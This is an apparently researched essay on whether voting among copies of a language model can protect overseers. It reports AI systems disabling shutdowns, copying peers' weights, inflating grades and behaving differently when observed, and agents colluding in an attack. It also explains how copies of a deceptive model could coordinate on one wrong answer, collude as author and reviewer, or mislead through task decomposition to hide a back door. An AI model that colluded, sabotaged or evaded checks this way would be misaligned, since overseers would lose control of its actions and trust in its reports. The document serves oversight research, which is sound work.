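A plurality vote accepts the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes. It can therefore return the right answer when a model is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. But if the model gives the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time, a vote over nine samples returns the right answer less than 10% of the time.

Honest models already tend to choose the same wrong answers. A deceptive model has a further reason to repeat an error, because often only one answer serves its aim. For example, to protect a back door in a program, it has to report that the program is safe.

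Sometimes several wrong answers would serve a deceptive model equally well. An overseer might show the copies five programs and ask which one has the back door. Naming any of the four safe programs would protect the fifth, so the copies could scatter their votes among those four. The plurality would still be wrong, because no copy would name the program with the back door. Scattered votes help the overseer only when enough copies give the right answer. If the model names the program with the back door on 30% of calls and spreads the remaining 70% evenly over the other four, each of those gets 17.5%, and the overseer can find the back door with a large vote. A deceptive model that cannot control every call therefore has good reason to settle on one wrong answer.

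### The worst case for a fixed error rate

If each voter's average error rate is held fixed, some patterns of error can hurt a vote more than perfect correlation does. Suppose three voters answer 20 questions and each gets two wrong, an error rate of 10%. If all three miss the same two questions, the majority is wrong on those two, which is also 10%.

If the first and second voters both fail one question, the first and third fail another, and the second and third fail a third question, each voter still fails only two, but the majority is wrong on three, or 15%. Identical errors are less efficient at making the majority wrong, because all three voters fail a question when two would be enough.

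| How the errors fall | Error correlation | Wrong majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | −0.11 | 0% |
| Independently | 0 | 2.8% |
| In pairs | 0.44 | 15% |
| All on the same questions | 1 | 10% |

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, worked through every way that three classifiers could each be right on six items out of ten. Of the 28 possible patterns, 12 made the majority more accurate than independent errors would have, 11 left it at 60%, and five made it worse than a single classifier. The majority's accuracy ranged from 40% to 90%. The classifiers were only moderately dependent in the worst pattern, while three identical classifiers scored 60%. A higher effective number of votes doesn't always mean a more accurate majority either. At a 10% error rate, the effective number is 1 for three identical voters and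 about 1.6 for three who are only ever wrong two at a time, although the majority is wrong more often in the second case.

A short argument gives the worst case for any panel. Let n voters each err with probability p, and let m be the smallest majority, which is (n + 1)/2 when n is odd. The expected number of wrong votes is np, whatever the dependence between the voters. Each time the majority is wrong, there are at least m wrong votes. The expected number of wrong votes must therefore be at least m times the probability of a wrong majority, so

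probability of a wrong majority ≤ np / m.

For p = 10%, this bound is 0.3/2 = 15% with three voters and 0.9/5 = 18% with nine. As the panel grows, the bound approaches 2p, so majority voting can never quite double the error rate. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) proves the same bound for combining statistical estimates and describes a pattern of errors that reaches it.

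There are 126 ways to choose five voters out of nine. Suppose nine voters answer 700 questions, and each possible group of five errs together on a different question, with no other errors. Each voter belongs to 70 of the groups and so errs on 70 questions, or 10%. The majority is wrong on 126 questions, or 18%, because every wrong majority has exactly five votes, the fewest possible.

A single model sampled three times cannot arrange for exactly two samples to err, because the samples are independent and each has the same chance of being wrong on a given question. For a majority vote of three, the most harmful policy with an average error rate of 10% errs on 75% of calls for 13.3% of the questions and never on the rest. The majority is then wrong 11.25% of the time, slightly more than the 10% for a model that always errs on a tenth of the questions. With nine samples, the highest possible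 rate is about 12.9%. To reach 15% with three samples or 18% with nine, the copies would have to take turns erring, which would require each copy to distinguish itself from the others.

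## How copies could coordinate without communicating

When copies of a deceptive model all receive the same question in the same words, they agree without coordinating because they share one policy. But overseers often give copies different jobs, and a shared policy does not by itself make their different actions fit together.

Suppose one copy writes a program and another reviews it. Sabotage works only if the author puts in a flaw and the reviewer lets it through. The author sees a request for code, while the reviewer sees finished code and a request to check it. Each has to recognise from its own prompt that there is something to gain, and then choose an action that fits what the other copy does.

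The author has to predict the reviewer. Let q be the probability that the reviewer lets the flaw through, G the gain to the author's aim if it does, and L the loss if the reviewer reports it. Putting in the flaw is worthwhile only if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

q > L / (G + L).

If getting caught is nine times as bad as success is good, a copy should insert an error only if it is more than 90% sure that the reviewing copy will let it through. It can estimate that probability by working out what it would do in the reviewer's place, which gives it a better guide than an unrelated model would have. The estimate could still be poor, because models may predict their own behaviour badly and the copy does not know exactly what the reviewer's prompt will contain.

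Code also contains accidental flaws, and a reviewer that lets all of them through will soon look useless. To stay in use, it has to report the accidental flaws and pass over the deliberate ones, without the author telling it which are which.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people solve problems of this kind without talking. In his famous example, cited in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), two friends lose each other in New York City and must each decide where to go. Many places would work equally well if both friends chose the same one. They succeed by picking a focal point, a choice that stands out to both of them. *Other-Play* notes that focal points usually depend on features outside the abstract game, which have meaning because the players share some earlier context. If all the meeting places were unnamed and looked alike, the friends could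 only guess.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Players who choose at random win 1% of the time. Each matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their number if the other's stayed the same, and standard theory gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another. Yet people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

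Aharon and colleagues describe this with a salience function, which scores each equilibrium by how strongly it stands out to a player. Two players with the same function will rank the same equilibrium first, unless there is a tie for first place, while players with different functions may not. Shared training therefore makes focal points easier to find. Copies have the same weights, so whatever stands out to one will stand out to another that sees a similar prompt.

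Random sampling weakens this coordination only a little. If a model chooses option j with probability pⱼ, two copies match with probability equal to the sum of the pⱼ². For example, if a model chooses one of five options 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, two copies match 65% of the time. Two models with the same spread of probabilities but different top options match less than 9% of the time, compared with 20% if both chose uniformly at random.

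### How well models coordinate in games

To measure this, Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the version of the task, the model chose freely, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to match the partner's choice. The prompts described the partner only as "another LLM" (large language model). Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

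The score is the chance that two randomly selected players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. On a question with five options, a score of 2.5 means that two players match half the time, and the maximum score of 5 means that they always match.

| Questions and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
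| Amsterdam, match the partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match the partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Each model column pools two or three large models from one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outscored the models on the Nottingham questions that involved a partner. The models scored substantially higher when pooled within a single family, as one would expect if similar training produces similar focal points.

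The free-choice rows matter most for an overseer. People who chose freely matched only slightly more often than chance, and their scores rose sharply when they tried to match. The models' scores were already high under free choice and rose much less. Most of the models' agreement came from similar habits of choice, which operate whether or not a model is trying to match a partner.

Some of the models' focal points would not occur to most people. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime. On a question about prizes, people matched by choosing money and scored 4.33. The models tended to choose chocolate and scored 2.71 when they tried to match, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when choosing freely.

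More reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. Choosing the first option helps only if both players see the options in the same order, and an author and a reviewer would rarely see the same list.

Aharon and colleagues also tried a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players divide a set of disks without talking, and both lose points on any disk they assign differently. When a model played one side against recorded human choices, the combined payoff was 60.8, compared with 51.5 for two people. The model behaved much like a player programmed to cooperate.

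These games were harmless, and the prompts stated the rules and rewards. Copies attempting sabotage would have to work out on their own that they were in a game and what counted as winning. The main results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, so they probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

Collusion means several AI instances acting together against the overseer's purpose, with or without communicating. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that collusion is not inevitable, even among superintelligent systems, and that designers can make it very difficult. He lists conditions that favour it and others that disrupt it.

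| | Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Free between any pair | Only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible |
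| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Not shared |

Drexler points out that the conditions that disrupt coordination are often good engineering practice anyway. A designer who wants reliable answers has reason to have varied systems propose them and other systems criticise them, and can give each system only the information its task requires.

Copies of a model are as similar as possible, so adding more of them does not make collusion harder the way adding independent actors would. If nine independent actors each have a 10% chance of refusing to join a plot, all nine join only 39% of the time. If nine copies have the same 10% chance of refusing but always choose alike, all nine join 90% of the time, and the figure is the same for any number of copies. A plot can also succeed without every copy, because it needs only a majority of the votes.

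One critic of Drexler's argument questioned whether larger numbers always make collusion harder, pointing out that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors also make large human conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because extra members help the plotters if a fraction of the group is enough and hurt them if everyone has to take part.

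### Whether capable systems would cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, rejected Drexler's conclusion. He thinks that if 20 systems are much smarter than their overseers and can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is arrogant to expect that the overseers could make them choose betrayal, because the systems may find strategies that the overseers missed. In his view, the systems could cooperate even with different goals, as long as they had something to gain from it and could model one another's reasoning well enough.

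An example that Yudkowsky endorsed shows why conflicting goals may not protect the overseer. Two AI systems each want sole control of the world. Each values its own victory at 1, and values either the other's victory or its own shutdown at 0. If they expose each other, people shut both down and each gets 0. If they defeat the humans together and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5, so both do better by cooperating. They would gain nothing by cooperating if each valued the other's victory at −1, because the coin toss would then also be worth 0. Yudkowsky doubted that developers have nearly enough control over AI goals to build systems so opposed to each other. Copies that share a goal about the world would not need the coin toss, because control by either copy would serve that goal.

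Drexler replied, in part, that he claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would not collude, so describing one that would does not refute him. Dismissing the whole approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either way and accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked what such systems could do to stop stronger ones from causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. Drexler thought the weaker systems could help people plan and build defences in advance.

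Drexler conceded that copies given identical inputs "collude" in a trivial sense, and that they might also give mutually supporting deceptive answers when their inputs differ. For some purposes, he said, a designer has to treat several copies as a single source of information. He maintained that limits on communication still help, because copies cannot coordinate on anything that depends on new information only one of them has. For example, a copy that chose at random where to put a flaw could not tell the copy reviewing its work which part to overlook.

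The two therefore disagree mainly about systems that differ from one another, and much less about a panel of copies. How much each condition matters is still unresolved. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems, is seeking work on how the number of agents, their similarity and their forms of communication affect collusion.

### Christiano's cookie thieves

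The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already examined the question in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He imagines two agents who can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. The other agent can stop the theft, and then it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. It seems that neither agent will ever steal, because the other always gains by stopping the theft.

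Christiano shows how easily this reasoning fails. If the agents can make binding promises, each can promise not to interfere as long as the other does the same. If they meet every day, they can cooperate without promises. Suppose both stay silent until one betrays the other, after which neither steals. An agent that betrays the other gets 2 today, from its own cookie and from stopping the other's theft, and nothing afterwards. An agent that stays silent gets 1 every day. Staying silent is at least as good as betraying if a reward tomorrow is worth at least half as much as the same reward today.

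Copies might be able to coordinate without promises or repeated meetings. A copy that treats the other's behaviour as fixed will interfere, since this adds 1 to its payoff. But a copy may instead reason that the other is running the same policy and will do whatever it does. If both steal, each gets 1 − 2 = −1 when both interfere and 1 when neither does. A copy that reasons this way will not interfere, even if the two meet only once.

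Whether copies coordinate without communicating depends on their decision theory, the rule they use to connect their choices with the consequences. Christiano suggested that developers could favour decision theories that are easier to analyse. One of Drexler's critics liked the idea of a model that treats its own copy as a stranger, but knew of no way to build one.

Christiano was not convinced that collusion would defeat designs made of several AI systems, mainly because of how developers train them. The standard method, gradient descent, changes a model's weights in small steps to improve its score on the inputs it actually receives. If a small change would make the model stop a theft, its score on that input would rise by 1, so training pushes it to interfere. The model gets no credit for losing a point now in the hope of a favour later. For convex problems, where training can't get stuck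 on a solution that is only better than its close neighbours, a theorem guarantees that the model's average score will approach that of the best fixed alternative.

Christiano acknowledged that training a neural network, which is not a convex problem, might produce an agent that has its own way of making decisions and colludes. He also broadly agreed that designers should not rely on conflict between several agents' long-term goals to keep them honest. His argument is somewhat reassuring about reviewers that care only about the score on the current task, but a deceptive model by definition has an aim beyond that.

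### Models that protect other models

The ability to coordinate matters little if a model has no inclination to use it. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a forum post from 2026, recommends studying ability and inclination separately and argues that training models to work in teams encourages both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack, so the incident is evidence that the agents were inclined to act together, but not that they could do so without communicating.

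*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would protect another AI model without being told to. Each worked for a fictional company, where it either graded the other model (the peer) or managed the files that held the peer's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the peer's shutdown. The model also saw a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which showed how well the two had worked together in the past.

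All eight models sometimes protected the peer, in ways that included inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown, copying its weights to another server, and following the rules only when they seemed to be observed. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. The models protected a peer less if it had been uncooperative, but they still did so. Having a peer present also affected how the models protected themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time with a peer present and 1% of the time without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, which an overseer can see.

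Other researchers repeated parts of the experiment with five of the models, running 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and peer history. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to peers with a better history. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different figures when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. The effect seems real, but the highest rates depend on the model version and the set-up.

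### A stable aim, a role or unclear instructions

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the original research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. Her team's possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve other models.

It is reasonable to suspect that unclear or loaded instructions caused the misbehaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. The scheming almost disappeared when the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such language. In the replication, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of its misaligned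 transcripts. Simple misunderstanding therefore looks unlikely in this case, although an AI model classified the transcripts, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of its behaviour.

The evidence for a stable aim is weaker. In the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less than smaller ones, though not at every step up in size. So much variation fits better with a role that the model picks up from the scenario, although a model with a fixed aim could also vary its behaviour for tactical reasons.

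Voting among copies can still fail if they all pick up the same role from the same cues. The role may also survive further training in a different form. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of training after it had learned to follow instructions. The combined rate of the four behaviours hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. Copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, which would have looked like a large improvement to an overseer who tested only for that, but behaving differently under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

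The evidence also does not point to a special loyalty among AI systems. The replication replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, and found no significant difference in how often four models protected the person and the AI. This fits an overly broad idea of harm better than solidarity with other machines. It does not settle whether models favour their own copies over other models. Testing that would require keeping the history and the quality of the work the same and changing only whether the peer is a copy.

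For now, there is better evidence that copies coordinate because they are similar than because they favour one another. Peer-preservation is also easier than joint sabotage, because only the reviewer has to act, whereas an author planning sabotage would need to expect the reviewer to stay silent. A 97% chance of silence would be enough even if getting caught were nine times as bad for the author as succeeding was good, but a 31% chance would not. The experiments measured how often models protected a peer from shutdown, and models might let a deliberate flaw through at a quite different rate.

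## Deliberate errors in a task split into subquestions

The smallest division of labour has two roles, an author and a reviewer. When a task is too big for one model call, an overseer can split it among thousands of copies of the model. A deceptive model could then put an error in the part of the task given to any copy.

### How errors travel up a tree

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a program of 1,000 functions contains a back door. One copy splits the question into ten, one for each part of the program. Other copies keep splitting each question into ten until every question concerns a single function and one call can answer it. Then, at each node of the tree where a question was split, a copy combines the ten answers below it into one, and the overseer receives the answer at the top.

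A node that needs all ten of its subanswers to be right fails about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if each subanswer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. If three copies instead answer each subquestion and the node accepts the majority answer, each subanswer is wrong with probability 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03%, and the node fails only about 0.3% of the time.

In a larger tree, the overseer can either vote only on answers to the smallest subquestions or run each branch three times and vote at every level. The table shows how often the answer at the top of the tree is wrong, ignoring mistakes in splitting questions and combining answers.

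| Smallest subquestions | No voting | Vote of three on the smallest subquestions | Vote of three at every level | All copies err on one target subquestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.9% | 0.03% | 100% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 26% | 0.0002% | 100% |

With a vote at every level, an error rate of ε at one level becomes about 10 × 3ε² = 30ε² at the next. This is smaller than ε when ε is below 1/30, so a deeper tree is more reliable than a shallow one, although each level multiplies the number of calls by 30. Voting only at the end is much worse. A tree of 100 subquestions with no votes inside it fails 63% of the time, and a majority vote over three such trees fails 70% of the time if the failures all give the same wrong answer.

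In the last column, the back door is in one function, and all three copies that examine it vote that it is harmless. Every node above combines its answers correctly and passes the error up. Running the branch again produces the same result. The model has answered 999 of 1,000 subquestions correctly (99.9%), and an overseer who checks 50 subanswers at random has a 5% chance of picking the false one.

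Passing more information up the tree does not protect against deliberate errors either. In the nine-worker hierarchy from *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, the three leads can pass on their vote counts instead of just the winning answer. The hierarchy is then exactly as accurate as a direct vote of all nine workers. But the vote for a deliberate error would be unanimous, so the counts would not expose it.

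Correlation between errors helps the overseer when the errors are in different subquestions, but hurts when they are in copies answering the same subquestion. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies a tax task with five required steps, such as classifying a sale and finding the rate. If errors in different steps cluster on the same hard cases, the whole task succeeds more often than the steps' separate accuracies would suggest. If they fall on different cases, or arise when one agent hands work to another, it succeeds less often. The ten-part node would fail only 1% of the time if all ten subanswers always failed together, and 10% of the time if no two ever did. When a deceptive model errs on a single subquestion, in every copy, its errors are correlated across copies but not across subquestions, which is worse for the overseer in both respects.

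Designs that vote within a tree usually rule out deliberate errors by assumption. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) splits business tasks into small actions and votes on each. It assumes that calls with different random seeds err independently, that each call is wrong less than half the time, and that when copies err, they rarely all give the same wrong answer. It caps the probability of matching errors at 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question this cap is 1, which excludes nothing. On a question it targeted, a deceptive model would be wrong more than half the time whatever the seed.

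### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano discussed the problem of accumulating errors in 2016. Many weak agents working together can do more than any one of them, but the group is less reliable than its members if a single bad decision can ruin the result. His remedy was to turn a policy that usually works into one that works much more reliably, which he called reliability amplification.

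He starts with a random draw that produces an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The goal is a group whose chance of behaving badly is far below ε. An ordinary majority vote relies on correct answers matching, but an open-ended task may have many good answers, so Christiano added a discussion:

1. Draw three agents separately.
2. Let them talk for a while, and then have each propose an action.
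3. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent can approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Pick at random from the proposals with the most approvals.

If each of the three agents has an independent chance ε = 1% of being adversarial, all three are aligned 97% of the time, and the group acts well. At least two are adversarial about 0.03% of the time, and the group fails. In the remaining 2.9% of cases, exactly one is adversarial. Choosing a proposal at random would select the adversary's in a third of those cases, for a total risk of about 1%, which is no better than using a single agent.

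Any reduction in risk therefore depends on whether the two aligned agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they reduce the adversary's chance of winning to 10%, the total risk is about 0.32%. If they always reject the bad proposal, it falls to 0.03%, the same 3ε² − 2ε³ as in a majority vote. Christiano treated a reduction to the order of ε² as roughly the best case. With imperfect recognition, he thought the risk would more likely fall by a constant factor. That reduction has to make up for the reliability lost each time agents split a task, and the discussion leaves them less time to think. He considered it plausible, but not certain, that the reduction would be large enough.

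The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. If the adversary is a superintelligence and the other two agents are human, it will probably dominate the discussion. Even if the humans reject its proposal, it can steer them towards whichever of their own two proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

Good answers also have to be recognisable. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing among them at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree on one, there may be no way to tell their answers from the bad one, and the risk of picking it stays at 1%. Long tasks make agreement harder, because an action may belong to a plan that only one agent understands. The group then needs a shared plan that the others can continue if that agent fails.

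The calculation also assumes three separate draws. Three copies of a model from one training run are a single draw, so if that run produced a deceptive model, all three participants in the discussion are adversaries.

### Inputs on which every copy fails

Christiano required an aligned agent to behave well on every input. Some agents behave well on most inputs but nearly always fail on a few, and voting makes them even more likely to fail on those few.

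He used himself as an example. He might feel an urge to see the world destroyed on one day in a million, so a large group of his copies could easily include one that felt it. But if a clever argument persuaded one copy to sabotage the group, it would also persuade ten copies who heard it.

He treated this as a separate problem, security amplification. The aim is to combine agents into a group that is much harder to attack than any one of them, where an attack is an input that makes an agent stop cooperating. Voting cannot do this, so he proposed splitting up the input. For example, if an agent fails whenever it sees a certain phrase, some copies can see only single words while others work with descriptions of what the words mean, so no copy has to see the phrase. He hoped that very simple questions could not contain an attack, and that a large question containing one could be broken into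 pieces that were all safe. He later wrote that this splitting method, which he called meta-execution, could not work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

A target question resembles an attack because every copy fails on it, but in Christiano's case the attack comes from an outsider trying to exploit the weaknesses of honest agents. Those agents can protect one another by treating the input with suspicion and dividing it carefully. If the model itself is deceptive, the copies that divide the input have the same aim as the copies that answer.

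### A million steps without an error

Voting within a divided task can work very well against accidental errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models working alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

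Each call made only one move. The prompt gave the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current positions. The copy returned its move and the new positions, which went into the prompt for the next step. At every step, the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the probability that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

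1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the chance of error at each step is about one in a billion, so the whole task would fail about 0.1% of the time. A simple majority of three would be wrong three times in a million, and would get every step right only about 4% of the time. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even longer tasks are practical.

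The system also discarded any response that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or word fragments), then sampled again. It did this because a model whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to write long responses and break the format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. With these rules, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

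However, the errors were not fully independent. If every step had been equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. They were both wrong on many more steps when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of response reduced the number of these steps.

One step took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from the bottom up, and some copies took the wrong end of a list for the top, so they treated disk 13 as free to move instead of disk 2. Those copies gave two different answers for the resulting positions, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt to break up errors that resampling does not remove.

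The method works only if the right answer is likely to come up and no wrong answer is more likely. The experiment gives no evidence about a model that breaks this condition on purpose, since nothing gave the model a reason to fail. If every copy had deliberately chosen the same wrong move at one step, the first three votes would have agreed and the voting would have stopped, as on an easy step. A deliberate error can also be short and correctly formatted, so the filter would not remove it. A simple program can check that every move in the puzzle is legal and that the stack reaches the right peg, a safeguard that most work lacks.

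### When a model merges the answers

Many tasks need judgement to combine subanswers. A model reads the answers and the reasons for them, then writes a new answer, which can work better than counting the answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that when the steps of a problem can be checked, as in mathematics, a single agent with a correct step can convince others who verify it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that correlated errors are a reason to examine the reasoning rather than count the answers.

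The drawback is that one persuasive agent can have far more influence than one vote. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested this in a mixture of agents, in which several models successively improve on one another's answers. Three models wrote first answers, three more read these and wrote new ones, and a seventh wrote the final answer. The researchers instructed one of the second three to deceive.

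One deceptive agent lowered the system's win rate from 49.2% to 37.9% on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. The model that wrote the final answer scored 38.1% by itself, so the deceptive agent eliminated the whole benefit of the other six agents.

The damage was greater on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The final model could not see the text and relied on the others, which each had only part of it. The honest agents knew the right answer and argued for it without naming it. Accuracy was 92.8% with honest agents, but 44.3% when one of the second three argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. With no help, the final model scored 37.9%. A majority vote among those three agents should still have given the right answer, because the two honest ones knew it.

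This was the most severe case that Wolf and colleagues found. When every agent except the final model had the whole text, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8% with a mid-sized Llama as the final model, and from 99.0% to 91.8% with the largest Llama. When all six advisers were deceptive, the mid-sized Llama was right only 8.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when it had no advice. This six-adviser setup is the closest match to a tree in which copies of a deceptive model supply every subanswer, although its final model was still honest.

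In tests by Wolf and colleagues, the best defence sorted the advisers' responses into two groups by similarity of meaning and discarded the smaller group before the final model read the rest. This raised accuracy on QuALITY from 44% to 82% and fully restored the win rate on AlpacaEval. Asking the final model repeatedly, with different subsets of advisers, and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on QuALITY to only 61%. These defences depend on honest agents outnumbering deceptive ones. If two of the three advisers were copies of a deceptive model, the filter would tend to discard the honest one's response.

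### Who sees the whole question

Splitting a task might still prevent deliberate errors by hiding the target. A copy asked whether one function writes past the end of a block of memory may not know that anyone is looking for a back door, or that this function is part of one. Suppose a copy recognises the target only 30% of the time, and that when it does, each of the other two conditions for a deliberate error still holds 90% of the time. A single copy then errs on 24% of calls, and a majority of nine copies errs about 4% of the time if recognition varies independently from call to call. But copies with the same prompt see the same clues, so recognition may not vary at all.

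Christiano's work on attacks suggests a way to judge how well a subquestion hides its purpose. For example, asking when an event happened might help establish whether it caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. In his analysis, splitting a question into 16 parts makes the parts simpler if someone who sees one part has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. He wanted this to keep attacks out, but it would also make it hard for a copy to tell what its answer was for.

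Meyerson and colleagues expect a similar benefit from very small steps. They argue that giving each agent a narrow view of the task makes agents easier to control and audit, and that running several agents independently on each step makes collusion harder. The narrow view is an advantage, and withholding information is one of Drexler's conditions for disrupting collusion. But the extra agents add little if they are copies that share a policy.

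The copy that writes the decomposition, however, sees the whole question and can mislead the overseer even if every subanswer is true. If the back door works only when two functions run together, this copy can ask about each function separately, get 1,000 correct answers of "harmless", and still lead the overseer to the wrong conclusion. It could also word one subquestion so that the copy answering it recognises the target. The copy that combines the answers also has to know the original question, and it can misreport the answers it receives.

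In the Hanoi experiment, people supplied the strategy in advance, so no model had to decide how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues also tested a more general system on multiplication, in which copies of a model proposed ways to split each problem and other copies voted on the proposals. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. Voting can remove a bad decomposition that arises by chance, but copies of a deceptive model could propose the same misleading decomposition and then vote for it.

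Splitting a task into small pieces also leaves fewer agents able to contradict a false answer. In the mixture of agents, deception did more harm when each agent had only part of the text. Removing the deceptive agent raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though this also removed its part of the text.

Some tasks do not divide well. Christiano expected the quality of a translation to fall if no translator could read the whole sentence. Limited context protects the overseer most when people can write the decomposition themselves and each piece makes sense alone, as in the Towers of Hanoi. A search for a back door that spans several functions may need someone to read them together, and a copy that reads them together has a much better chance of recognising the target.

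## What disagreement between samples can reveal

Disagreement between samples may help an overseer who can't trust the majority. Suppose nine copies of a model examine a function, and seven call it harmless while two report a back door. The overseer now has a reason to inspect the function, whichever side is right. Unlike voting, this use of repeated sampling doesn't require most of the samples to be right, because one differing answer is enough to prompt an inspection.

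### Detecting errors by resampling

Researchers have built alarms like this to catch hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe one of the best known. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, at a temperature above zero.
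2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Compute −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j.

Ten answers that all mean the same thing score 0, an even split between two meanings scores 1, and ten different meanings score 3.3. A high score is a sign that the model may be making things up. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

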